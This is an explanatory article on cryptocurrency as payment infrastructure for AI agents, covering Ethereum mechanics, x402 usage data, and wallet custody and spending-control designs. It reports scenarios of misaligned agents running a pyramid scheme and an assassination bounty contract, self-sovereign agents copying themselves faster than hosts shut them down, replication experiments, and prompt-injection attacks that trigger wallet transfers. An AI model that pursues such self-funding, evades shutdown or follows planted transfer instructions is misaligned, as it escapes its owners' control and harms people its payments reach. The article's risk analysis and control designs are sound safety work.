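# Cryptocurrency as permissionless money for autonomous AI agents

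## Keys, blockchains, stablecoins and AI agents: the basic ideas

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly and that no single company or government runs. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, is the oldest in wide use. Ethereum followed in 2015 and added programs that can hold money and pay it out themselves. Owning either currency requires no account at a firm, only a secret number, which software can hold as well as a person can. This is why cryptocurrency has drawn interest as money for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan and act through software tools with little or no step-by-step human approval. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the freedom to open accounts and move funds without registration among the features of cryptocurrency that bear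 directly on AI. Such a system is usually called permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the protocol's rules can use it without an account application or identity check.

### One payment from start to finish

Ethereum is the best example because, according to *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), most payments AI agents make today run on it or on networks built on top of it. Suppose a program has to pay a supplier 1 ETH (ether, Ethereum's own currency).

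The program first needs a private key, the secret number that signs transactions. Whoever has the key controls the funds at the matching address. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the Ethereum project's developer documentation, gives the key's length as 64 hexadecimal characters, which allows about 10^77 different keys. With that many, a key picked at random will in practice never match somebody else's, and nobody will guess it. The program computes a public key from the private key using elliptic-curve arithmetic, which is quick to do but, as far as cryptographers have publicly shown, infeasible to reverse. It then puts the public key through a hash function (a procedure that scrambles any input into a number of fixed length), keeps the last 20 bytes and writes them in hexadecimal with "0x" in front. The resulting 42 characters are the address, the public identifier to which funds on the blockchain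 belong. All this takes a fraction of a second, costs nothing and needs no internet connection.

A new address is empty, so someone has to send it ether before it can pay anyone. The program then writes a transaction. *Transactions*, from the same documentation, lists the contents: the sender's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the most the sender will pay in fees, and a counter called a nonce. The nonce goes up by one with each transaction, which prevents the supplier from submitting the same signed payment twice. The program signs the transaction with the private key. Anyone can check the signature against the sender's address without seeing the key, and a signature made for one payment is not valid for any other.

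The documentation describes the kind of account that can start a payment as "an account managed by a human, not a contract", but nothing enforces the requirement that the manager be human. The computers that receive a transaction check that the sender has enough ether and has signed with the correct key, as *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* explains, and software can meet both conditions.

Ethereum charges a fee for each transaction based on the work it causes, measured in units of "gas". A plain transfer of ether takes 21,000 units regardless of the amount. In an example from *Gas and fees*, the network's minimum price is 10 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and the sender adds a tip of 2 gwei, so the fee is 21,000 × 12 = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ETH. At $2,000 per ether, that is about 50 cents. The protocol destroys the part that covers the minimum price, and the tip goes to whoever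 adds the transaction to the ledger. The price per unit changes with demand. *Transactions* uses 200 gwei per unit for the same transfer, which comes to 0.0042 ETH, or $8.40 at the same ether price. The sender must pay the fee in ether, so a program whose address holds only some other token cannot move that token until it gets a little ether or finds someone willing to cover the fee.

The signed transaction spreads from computer to computer and waits in a pool of pending payments. Every 12 seconds the protocol randomly picks one validator to gather pending transactions into a block and propose adding it to the ledger. A validator is a computer whose operator has deposited at least 32 ETH as a guarantee of good behavior. Other validators rerun the transactions, check that the results agree, and vote. If a validator provably cheats, for instance by proposing two different blocks for the same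 12-second slot, the protocol destroys some or all of its deposit.

The supplier can see the payment as soon as a block includes it, but the payment becomes hard to undo only some minutes later. Validators vote on checkpoints 32 blocks, or 6.4 minutes, apart. A checkpoint needs votes from two-thirds of all deposited ether, and a second successful round finalizes the earlier blocks. That normally takes about 15 minutes. To reverse a finalized block, attackers would have to lose at least a third of all deposited ether. Chainstack, a company that rents out access to blockchain computers, puts the total deposit at close to 40 million ETH, so a third is around 13 million ETH, or about $27 billion at $2,000 each. Bitcoin has no deposits. Its security rests on the electricity and hardware an attacker would need to rewrite the ledger, and a payment grows steadily harder to reverse without ever becoming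 formally final. A sender who types the wrong address can't reverse the payment either. Wu writes that once an agent has sent money, "there is no undo button".

Recent warnings have cast doubt on the claim in *Ethereum accounts* that nobody can work out a private key from a public one. On December 2, 2026, three US cybersecurity bodies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as reported by Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. One of them, the National Security Agency, issued new guidance telling operators of sensitive government systems to remove several cryptographic methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use. The guidance does not say that anyone has broken these methods. Three days after the warning, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found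 weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public and have withheld the details. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, went further and advised organizations to assume that anything using elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

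If the weakness does reach the curve that Ethereum uses, addresses that have already sent a payment would be more exposed. Anyone can compute the sender's public key from a signature, whereas an address that has only received money shows just a hash of the public key. For now, the payment works as described, and no one has publicly shown a way to get from an Ethereum public key to the private key, though that can't be called impossible.

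### The bank account compared

Before moving any money, a bank must establish which legal person, human or company, its customer is. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain that these know-your-customer (KYC) checks help governments because a bank that knows who its customers are can monitor their payments, halt suspicious ones and freeze the accounts involved. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot hold a bank account of its own. It can spend from an account that belongs to someone else, and Marino and Juels note that several payment companies already let agents buy things for consumers in this way.

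On a blockchain, nobody performs the first check, so Marino and Juels conclude that accounts there "can never be frozen". This is about right for ether and bitcoin, but the companies behind the largest dollar tokens can freeze them at any address.

Addresses are pseudonymous rather than anonymous. The ledger requires no identity check and contains no names, but anyone can see the amount of each ordinary payment and the two addresses involved, and the record is permanent. One person or program can create any number of addresses, but anyone who learns who controls an address can read its whole history.

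### Coins, stablecoins and wallets

Ether and bitcoin are native coins, which means the protocol itself creates them and no company owes their holders anything. Their price is whatever buyers will pay, and it can move a long way in a day. Marketplace's *The reason behind crypto's plunge could reach far beyond the digital currency* (2026) reports that bitcoin fell more than 11 percent on December 3, 2026, after the warnings about cryptography. International Business Times' *Crypto and its Related Stocks Plummet Over AI Cryptography Fears. Bitcoin Plummets* (2026) reports that ether lost over 9 percent in the same sell-off and that neither network had a confirmed breach.

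Money with a fluctuating value is of little use to a program that has to pay a $40 bill next week. The common solution is a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Companies issue the largest ones, such as USDC and USDT, and back them with reserves of cash and short-term government debt. A USDC holder therefore relies on the issuer much as a depositor relies on a bank, though the token moves between addresses like any other. Wu finds that stablecoins, particularly USDC, are the main medium of exchange for AI agents, because agents need stable prices.

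A wallet is software that manages keys and sends transactions. The coins exist only as entries on the ledger, although people often say that a wallet "contains" them. The important difference between wallets is who holds the private key. The user holds it in a self-hosted wallet, while a company holds it in an exchange-held (or custodial) wallet and the user has a login and a claim on the company. The company is typically an exchange, where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Such companies often have to check identities as a bank does, and they can refuse a withdrawal.

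The two arrangements also fail differently. Wu notes that the Bitcoin and Ethereum networks kept running in October 2025 when an outage at Amazon's cloud service took down Coinbase and several other trading platforms. Customers of those platforms had to wait, while someone with a private key and another way to reach the network could still pay. But an exchange can reset a customer's forgotten password, while nobody can reissue a lost private key. Several companies now sell wallets designed for AI agents, which mix the two arrangements in various ways.

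### Smart contracts and liquidity pools

Some Ethereum addresses have no private key. They belong to smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that can hold funds and pay them out according to rules in their code. A contract might hold a buyer's 1 ETH and release it to the seller once certain data arrives, so neither has to trust the other. A developer pays a fee to put a contract on the blockchain, and after that nobody, including the developer, can change the code at that address. Many developers still keep some control by writing a contract that runs code from a second contract, which they can replace. Most tokens, including stablecoins, are smart contracts that keep a list of balances. Sending 100 USDC means calling the USDC contract to move 100 from the sender's balance to the recipient's.

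A smart contract runs only when a transaction calls it, and validators rerun its code each time to check the result. Running a large AI model that way would be far too expensive, so AI agents usually run on ordinary servers rather than as smart contracts. They use private keys to sign transactions that call contracts.

Decentralized finance, or DeFi, is the name for trading, lending and similar services run by smart contracts. Its basic trading device is the liquidity pool, a contract that holds two or more tokens and lets anyone swap one for another at a price set by formula. In the simplest design the pool holds x units of one token and y of another, and it accepts any trade that leaves their product unchanged:

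x · y = k

A pool with x = 1,000 ETH and y = 2,000,000 USDC has a constant product k = xy of 2,000,000,000. The price for a very small trade is y/x, or $2,000 per ETH. If an agent sells the pool 1 ETH, the pool then has 1,001 ETH, and to keep the product constant it must have 2,000,000,000 ÷ 1,001 = 1,998,002 USDC, to the nearest dollar. The agent receives the difference, $1,998. In general, someone who sells an amount a of ETH receives y · a ÷ (x + a) USDC, which is always less than a times the small-trade price y/x.

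The missing $2 is slippage, the gap between the quoted price and the price a trade gets. It is 0.1 percent here because the trade added 0.1 percent to the pool's ether, and it grows with the trade's size. Most pools also take a fee for the people who deposited the tokens. At a common fee of 0.3 percent, the agent would get about $1,992, so on a trade this small the fee costs more than the slippage.

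After the sale, the pool's price for ether is about $1,996. If ether still sells for $2,000 elsewhere, other traders have a reason to buy from the pool until the gap is too small to cover their costs. The pool's price therefore follows the wider market without anyone setting it, and the contract does not check who is trading.

### AI agents and whose wishes they serve

Automated trading on blockchains is much older than today's AI, and most of it follows fixed rules, such as buying in one pool and selling in another when the price in the first is lower. An AI agent, as the term is used here, uses a language model to interpret a goal given in ordinary words, plan the steps and choose which tools to call. One of those tools may be a wallet. The model outputs a request to send a certain amount to a certain address, and the software around it signs and submits the transaction, perhaps after checking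 it against a spending limit. Wu reports that most agents now in use have such limits.

Marino and Juels sort the harm AI can do into error, misuse by bad actors and misalignment, where an AI's aims differ from what people intended. They call a system that has escaped human control "rogue AI". When money is involved, it helps to ask more simply who wants the payment to happen.

An agent usually acts for a user, a person or company that gives it a budget and a task, and it buys what the task needs. Most failures in this case are mistakes, such as the model inventing an address or misusing a tool. If a company deployed the agent, existing rules can hold that company responsible. A criminal may run the same software, which does exactly as instructed. The harm then comes from the instruction, and a human still controls the money and will probably want to spend it some day.

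Marino and Juels argue that an agent acting against or without any human's wishes could well seek money even if its final goal had nothing to do with money, because funds help with nearly any goal. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has included setting up a Bitcoin wallet among its tests of whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running. No bank would knowingly take such an agent as a customer, and it has no willing person whose name it can use, so it would depend on permissionless money far more than an agent working for a user or a criminal.

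A single agent can move from one of these situations to another. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that is told by its owner to increase its holdings and decides to launch a pyramid scheme. The owner wanted the profit but never asked for the fraud. An outsider can also trick a user's agent into paying the wrong party, so that the payment serves the thief. Wu's hardest case is an agent that an anonymous developer launches on decentralized infrastructure. Somebody wanted that agent to exist, but the authorities may be unable to find out who. If the developer later loses the means to stop it, the agent may keep spending when nobody wants it to.

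## Why cryptocurrency is said to suit AI agents, and how far agents use it

The argument for giving AI agents cryptocurrency starts from banks' identity checks. In August 2024 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the exchange Coinbase, argued that AI agents cannot get bank accounts but can get crypto wallets. Coinbase had just carried out a payment between AI agents, and later that year it released a toolkit for developers on the principle that "every AI Agent deserves a wallet", as Marino and Juels report. They also cite a prediction by Paolo Ardoino, head of USDT's issuer, Tether, that a trillion agents will use bitcoin and USDT. Both men run companies that would profit if agents used cryptocurrency, but Armstrong's basic point is correct.

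Advocates also say cryptocurrency suits very small payments, such as the one cent an agent might want to pay for a search result or a database lookup. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, give the standard US online card fee at the payment company Stripe as 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent purchase would be about thirty times the price. A transfer on Ethereum can cost 50 cents, so agents make such payments on cheaper networks, chiefly Base, which Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, put the network fees for 136.7 million payments on Base at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

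Allen and colleagues note that cryptocurrency lowered the transaction cost of one-cent purchases, but people still didn't make them, because deciding whether a web page is worth a few cents takes more effort than the money is worth. An agent can make that decision quickly, under a policy its user sets once.

### Three routes to harm

Marino and Juels accept that agents can use cryptocurrency in this way, and it worries them. They start from four properties of blockchains: sovereignty (no bank or government can block a payment), immutability (nobody can rewrite the ledger), pseudonymity, and the trustless exchange that smart contracts allow. They argue that these properties create three routes to harm that an agent with an ordinary bank account would not have: autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

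Marino and Juels's running example is an agent that launches a pyramid scheme. Suppose the scheme is a smart contract that pays early investors out of later investors' deposits. Autonomy, in their sense, means that nobody may be able to prevent or undo what the agent does. No authority can delete the contract, which may keep taking deposits after the owner has switched the agent off. Anonymity means that investigators who find the contract see only the address that created it. They may be unable to tell whether an agent is responsible, which one it is, or how many similar schemes it runs.

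Automaticity could help an agent hire people. In the example, the agent uses its proceeds to bet on the deaths of political figures, then publishes a second contract offering a bounty for their assassination. The contract pays automatically once it receives proof of the death, so a killer would not need to trust the agent or even know that it is software. The same mechanism could attract honest suppliers who don't know who their customer is.

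Marino and Juels concede that firms that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money can identify customers and stop payments, and that the public ledger can reveal a user's identity. They also acknowledge that Ethereum has undone past transactions at least once, and that some contracts include a way to cancel them. Fears about AI error, misuse and misalignment may be overblown, they add, or better training may remove much of the danger.

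After these concessions, the argument is strongest for an agent that holds native coins and avoids regulated exchanges. Even then, the pyramid scheme is a thought experiment. It would also need victims, who usually find such schemes through a website or social media account that a company can take down, even though the contract remains.

### The self-sovereign agent

The agent in the pyramid scheme has an owner. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, ask what an agent would need in order to do without one. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. They describe four levels on the way there:

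- At Level 1, a person supplies the accounts, the computing and the money, and can end the agent by switching it off.
- A Level 2 agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. It still depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has.
- A Level 3 agent starts copies of itself on other hosts, so losing one copy does not end it.
- A Level 4 agent also changes its own strategies, tools and code when platforms change their rules or a source of income dries up.

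An agent reaches Level 2 when it breaks even:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week, and C_op is its operating cost over the same period. C_op is the sum of what the agent spends on running the AI model (C_inf), outside tools and services (C_tool), servers and storage (C_cloud), cryptocurrency transaction fees (C_tx), and failed attempts that it has to repeat (C_retry).

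Qu and colleagues quote two figures that allow a rough estimate of an agent's profit. The AI company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations. A developer named Benavides reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. At those rates, running the model nonstop for a week (168 hours) would cost $168 and leave $32. If the $1 covers only the model, that $32 has to pay for everything else. Retries that added a fifth to the model's bill would cost $33.60 and turn the profit into a loss. But an agent that finished the week's posts in 60 hours would spend only $60 on the model.

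No agent has made the $32 as profit, because the figures come from different systems. One is a vendor's statement about its own product, and the other is a developer's account of a single week, which is weak evidence of the expected revenue E[R]. The $200 also came through an online platform, and such platforms normally pay an account holder whose identity they know.

Qu and colleagues themselves say the evidence for self-supporting agents is thin. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, in which leading agents completed only about 2.5 percent to a professional standard. Models have improved a lot since, so that figure probably understates what agents could earn now. They also note that benchmarks rarely measure revenue and cost together, and an agent can finish a job while spending more on it than the client pays.

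For Level 3 they add a condition for persistence:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which the agent gets new copies running, and λ_takedown is the rate at which others shut copies down. If hosts close each copy's account after ten weeks on average, each copy has to start more than one successor on average in that time. A small population can die out even when this condition holds, because the condition concerns only averages. In the simplest model, copies start and stop independently at constant rates. If they start 1.2 successors per takedown, a single copy's line has a 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83 percent, chance of eventually dying out. Starting with ten copies reduces the chance to about 16 percent. Real copies would not be independent, since a host that learns to recognize one can remove all the others it is running.

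Qu and colleagues consider cryptocurrency necessary for all this because agents have trouble getting bank accounts and because nobody can disable a wallet "at the protocol level". They also ask who would own the copies' money. Each copy could keep its own wallet, all of them could share one with the developer, or each could pay the developer a kind of tax on its surplus. They expect the shared and taxed arrangements to appear first because those reward the developer. Both would also leave a trail of payments toward a person.

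### Whether a wallet makes an agent autonomous

Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous. Ari Juels, who co-edited their survey, has also warned about agents with cryptocurrency. The survey says an agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on its own perception and learning rather than following fixed rules, and "execution autonomy" if others cannot tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither, since it does not make the model more capable and the operator can still turn off the server.

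According to Allen and colleagues, a wallet lets an agent pay automatically, without waiting for a person to approve. Ordinary financial systems can do this too, and software has used them for years. Allen and colleagues do grant blockchains one advantage, which is that the network treats an agent's payment just like a person's.

This is a good answer to the wallet industry, and Qu and colleagues in effect concede it when they say that a host can shut down a Level 2 agent regardless of its balance. It is a weaker answer to Marino and Juels, who worry about payments and contracts that outlast the agent. It also doesn't cover an agent that nobody wants to keep running, which can't fall back on a bank's automated payments.

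Elsewhere in the survey, Allen and colleagues treat such "unstoppable autonomous agents" as a serious risk. They report experiments by Pan and colleagues in which AI models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. Black and colleagues found that models could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside servers, but not the whole sequence, and that identity verification was a particular obstacle. An agent that avoids a bank's identity check may therefore still face one when it rents servers.

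*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) takes a position between the enthusiasts and the skeptics. It says that blockchain "does not make agents trustworthy" but supplies some things that agents need when they deal with strangers, such as programmable payments, lasting identifiers and records that others can audit. How much agents need these things is a practical question, and Allen and colleagues complain that the cryptocurrency industry has shown that agents can pay this way but has not shown with numbers that it is better than the alternatives.

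### The x402 standard and what the counts contain

The best evidence of how far agents use cryptocurrency comes from x402, a payment standard that Coinbase launched in May 2025. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web's basic protocol reserved for payments but which stayed largely unused. Visa says that Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed x402 and that the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, now looks after it.

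To buy something, such as a weather forecast, the agent's software sends a request to the seller's server. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address. The agent signs a message authorizing the transfer of that amount of USDC from its own address to the seller's, and repeats the request with the message attached. A company known as a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee, so the agent needs no ether. The server then delivers the forecast. The agent doesn't have to open an account with the seller, and no person has to approve the purchase.

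Published totals for x402 payments differ mainly because they cover different networks and periods. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted over 100 million payments on Base in roughly three quarters, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. Hodge (2026), writing for TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company, counted nearly twice as many in *Who's Actually Paying?*, but also included Solana and Polygon and covered several more months.

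| Count | Networks | Period | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base | Sept. 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana | Same | 49.5 million | $9.0 million | 18 cents |
| Hodge | Base, Solana, Polygon | May 2025 to Sept. 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Jin and colleagues | Base | 30 days to early Aug. 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | 5.5 cents |

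Ling and colleagues found 186.2 million payments worth $53.2 million across two networks, close to Hodge's total. An exact match is unlikely because the studies use different lists of facilitators and Ling and colleagues had to use a cruder method on Solana. Jin and colleagues' figures suggest that the value of payments has since fallen. Their total for one month is about a seventh of the monthly average on Base in the earlier period, though their shorter list of facilitators may explain part of the drop.

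A looser definition of an x402 payment gives much larger dollar totals. USDC's signed authorizations have many uses besides x402, so Ling and colleagues count only those that a known facilitator submitted. Without that restriction, the Base total rises by only 3.6 million payments but $728 million. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, traced the same type of transfer across several networks and found 90 percent of the dollars on Arbitrum. In August, nearly all of Arbitrum's share went through a single contract connected with moving USDC between blockchains, which is unrelated to agents buying things.

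Even the narrower counts include a lot of activity that is not trade. Because facilitators pay the network fees, anyone can make millions of payments at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues traced where the paying addresses got their money and where the receiving addresses sent it. They classify 21.2 percent of the payments on Base as fictitious, meaning that an address paid itself or that the money went around a closed group of addresses. Three addresses together made 27 million payments to themselves, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other on November 28, 2025.

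Another 63.8 percent took place inside groups of linked addresses. In the largest group, one funder supplied 337 wallets with money, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98 percent of its receipts back to the funder. Ling and colleagues do not call this category fake, because a company that manages wallets for real customers could produce a similar pattern. But payments inside one group are poor evidence of demand from independent buyers.

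The remaining 15 percent went to someone outside any group the researchers could identify. They conclude that independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments that could be shown to have reached services in x402's main public catalog from outside the seller's group. Few of those sellers earned much. Of the 624 catalog addresses that ever received a payment, half took in less than $4 in total, enough to run an agent for less than four hours at the $1 an hour that Qu and colleagues quote.

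Hodge tried to measure how much of the spending came from AI agents. He first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Payments by agents and by simple scripts leave identical records on the blockchain, so Hodge applied two tests to the pattern of payments from each address. The looser test accepts any address whose payments average under a dollar and vary in amount. The stricter test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the address either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Hodge estimated that agents accounted for 0.6 to 7.5 percent of the remaining spending, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million over some 16 months.

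Hodge acknowledges that this range could be too low. An agent that buys the same forecast at the same price every morning would count as a script. Still, the headline totals would be a fair measure of agent spending only if agents made far more of the fixed-price payments than the tests suggest. OpenZeppelin (2026), for example, quotes a report by the firm Keyrock that attributes $73 million over 176 million transactions to AI agents. Neither Hodge's results nor those of Ling and colleagues support treating such a total as agent spending.

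The payments also depend on companies more than the word "permissionless" suggests. Hodge finds that 99.6 percent of the value moved in USDC, whose issuer can freeze it. In Ling and colleagues' data, one facilitator handled 64 percent of the payments on Base. Avoiding a facilitator is easier than avoiding the issuer, because anyone willing to pay the network fee can submit a signed USDC authorization. Avoiding the issuer would require an agent to hold another currency, and few x402 sellers ask for one.

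### Agents that pay by card

Card companies and AI developers have meanwhile built ways for agents to shop with their users' existing accounts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is available first to US ChatGPT Pro subscribers, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the card number stays hidden from the agent, and the buyer keeps the card's usual protections for eligible disputes.

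When an agent makes a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). This is less automatic than x402 because a person approves every purchase, although OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Some retailers refuse to deal with agents at all, even those with a valid card.

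Cards make it easier to establish who is responsible for a payment. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an overview by the law firm Fenwick, describes how hard it is to verify that a user authorized an agent to make a particular payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to solve this. A payment over x402 proves only that someone had the wallet's key. Roberts (2026), writing in *Fortune*, expects agents to rely on both card networks and blockchains for now.

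The fixed card fee is also less of an obstacle than the one-cent example implies, because a buyer can pay in advance. Suppose an agent's user prepays a data seller $20. At 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, the card fee is 88 cents. The $20 buys 2,000 lookups at one cent each, so the card fee is about 0.04 cents per lookup, or about a sixth of the network fee for a single payment on Base.

Paying in advance requires an account with each seller and ties up $20 in each one, which makes no sense for an agent that needs one lookup from each of fifty sellers. x402 has an advantage for that kind of shopping, but Ling and colleagues found little sign of such shopping on Base, where the 40 busiest recipients had almost no payers in common.

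## How software can hold and control a private key

Where an agent's private key is stored determines who can spend its cryptocurrency and who can stop the agent. The simplest option is for the developer to generate a key and save it in a file on the agent's server, beside the agent's code, which reads the file whenever the model outputs a payment request. The key can also be placed in the agent's context, the text that the language model reads before it produces each reply. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that agents working with blockchains often need their users' private keys, which makes the agents a target.

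If the key is stored in a file, anyone who can read the file can take all the money, including the developer, an administrator at the hosting company and any intruder. Putting the key in the model's context is worse, because that text usually goes to the company that runs the model and may end up in logs, and the model can repeat the key in a reply. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, contrasts private keys with the access codes that ordinary web services issue. A service can limit a code to certain tasks and cancel it later, whereas a private key gives anyone who has it full control of the money, and nobody can cancel it. If a key leaks, the owner's only remedy is to move the money to a new address before the thief does.

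If the developer disappears, the agent can keep making payments until the hosting bill goes unpaid and the host deletes the server. After that, no one can move the money without another copy of the key.

A safer version keeps the key in a separate program that checks each of the agent's requests against a policy before signing. *AESP* (2026), a proposed design of this kind, derives every agent's key from a master key that the owner holds. The owner can freeze any agent, and can recompute its key if a server fails. The policy protects the money only if the agent has no other way to get a signature, and *AESP* assumes that developers will set the system up that way. Anyone who steals the master key can spend every agent's money.

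### Wallet companies and spending caps

Many developers leave the key with a company. Coinbase sells a wallet for agents in which the user sets a maximum for each session and Coinbase's systems enforce a limit on each transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI*. Amazon's cloud service offers a similar arrangement, in which a developer connects a wallet from Coinbase or Stripe's Privy, puts money in it and sets a limit per session. The agent can spend up to the limit, and either the user or the company can stop it. If the company fails, the user's access depends on whether the company had let the user export the key.

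A session limit does not cap the total loss, so an agent limited to $20 per session that starts 30 sessions a day can lose $600 a day. PYMNTS also reports that most agents still need a person to approve each transaction, which protects the money better than a cap but gives up much of the speed agents are supposed to bring.

Caps are useful because a thief can steal funds without having the key. An agent reads web pages, messages and its own stored notes, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of them. If the model follows them and requests a transfer to the attacker, the wallet signs it like any other. Allen and colleagues cite Patlan and colleagues, who used this kind of "context manipulation" to trigger malicious transfers by agents built on ElizaOS, an open-source toolkit. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on real software, but not how often it would succeed against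 agents in use.

Romandini and colleagues describe an ElizaOS component that scores a proposed transaction using the token's performance and market conditions, and blocks it if the score is too low. This could stop an agent from buying a worthless token, but it might not stop one from sending USDC to a thief, because nothing is wrong with the token. A limit on the amount works regardless of how the attacker fooled the model.

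### Two signatures out of three

An m-of-n multisignature wallet moves funds only when at least m of its n keys have signed the transfer. On Ethereum, the wallet is a smart contract that stores a list of n addresses and counts valid signatures. Suppose an agent, its owner and a guardian, such as a lawyer or a friend, each hold one key to a 2-of-3 wallet. To pay a $500 bill, the agent signs a proposed transfer and sends it to the owner, who checks it and signs too. The contract verifies both signatures and sends the payment.

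Any two of the agent, the owner and the guardian can spend the money together. The agent and the owner handle everyday bills, and the agent and the guardian can pay when the owner is away. The owner and the guardian can take the money back or replace the agent's key without the agent's cooperation. An attacker who fools the agent gets nothing unless the owner or the guardian also signs.

| What happens | Who can still spend | Consequence |
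|---|---|---|
| The agent's server is lost | Owner with guardian | They can give a new agent a key |
| The owner dies and nobody finds the key | Agent with guardian | The guardian can block any payment |
| The guardian disappears | Agent with owner | Losing one more key would lock the funds |
| Any two keys are lost | Nobody | The funds are locked permanently |
| A thief copies one key | All three pairs | The thief needs one more signature |
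| A thief copies two keys | All three pairs and the thief | The thief can take everything |

If each key has the same independent chance p of being lost in a year, and nobody replaces a lost key during that time, the chance of losing at least two is

3p² − 2p³

At p = 5 percent, this is about 0.7 percent, compared with 5 percent for a wallet with one key. The same formula gives the chance that a thief copies two keys. The benefit shrinks if the failures are linked, and most of it is lost if the owner stores the guardian's key on the same laptop as their own. An agent that deceives the guardian can also spend without the owner's agreement.

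Threshold cryptography applies the same 2-of-3 rule to a single private key. Allen and colleagues describe how several parties each hold a share of the key and sign together without any of them assembling the whole key. Many commercial custody services work this way.

The shares work like points on a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is 7 + 3x, so the secret is the line's height at x = 0. The agent gets the height at x = 1, which is 10, the owner gets the height at x = 2, which is 13, and the guardian gets the height at x = 3, which is 16. Any two points determine the line, so the agent and the owner could recover the secret as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. A single point is compatible with any secret, because a line can be drawn through it from any height at x = 0. Real systems use enormous numbers and wrap-around arithmetic so that a single share reveals nothing. In these systems,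 the parties exchange messages to compute a signature jointly, without recovering the secret.

Threshold signing produces one ordinary signature for an ordinary address, so it works on networks without smart contracts. Outsiders can't tell that several parties were involved or which two signed, whereas a multisignature contract normally leaves a record of the signers. Replacing a party is harder than with a multisignature contract. The remaining parties can issue new shares for the same address, but two people who kept their old shares could still sign together.

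### Accounts that enforce their own limits

An ordinary Ethereum address accepts any valid signature from its key, for any amount. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that agents need accounts with programmable checks and delegated signing, which ordinary addresses lack. A smart-contract account has both, since its code determines which signatures to accept and what each signer may do.

The owner can then give the agent a session key, a separate key with limited powers. The contract might let the agent use this key to spend up to 50 USDC a day for 30 days, and only at the addresses of three data sellers. A thief who copies the key can spend at most 1,500 USDC, and only with those sellers. The owner can cancel the key with one transaction. If the owner disappears, the agent can keep buying data until the 30 days are over. The remaining money then stays in the contract unless the owner named someone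 who can recover it. If the key had no end date, the agent could keep spending until the money ran out.

Ethereum has two main standards for accounts that run contract code. Under ERC-4337, the agent signs an instruction, an operator called a bundler submits it to the blockchain, and a contract called a paymaster can pay the fee in ether. EIP-7702 lets an existing address adopt a contract's code. But the address's original private key still has full control, so limits in the code restrict an agent only if it has a session key and no access to the original key.

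Allen and colleagues suggest adding circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast. They prefer such limits to reputation systems because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm, and by that point nobody can reverse the payments.

### Keys sealed inside a processor

In all of these designs, a person or company can take away the agent's power to spend. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor meant to keep its code and data secret even from the machine's owner, can remove that option. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that other software on the machine, including the host's operating system, can't read it. A program in a TEE can generate a private key that no person has ever seen. If the program has no command for exporting the key, even its developer can't use it to spend the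 money.

Strangers need a reason to believe that a key is really sealed in this way. Remote attestation is the procedure for checking, and on AMD's server chips it works roughly as follows:

1. The host loads the program. A small security processor on the chip computes a hash of the program's initial contents, called a measurement.
2. The program generates its private key and asks the security processor for a report. It includes a hash of its new address in the request, so that the report ties the address to the program.
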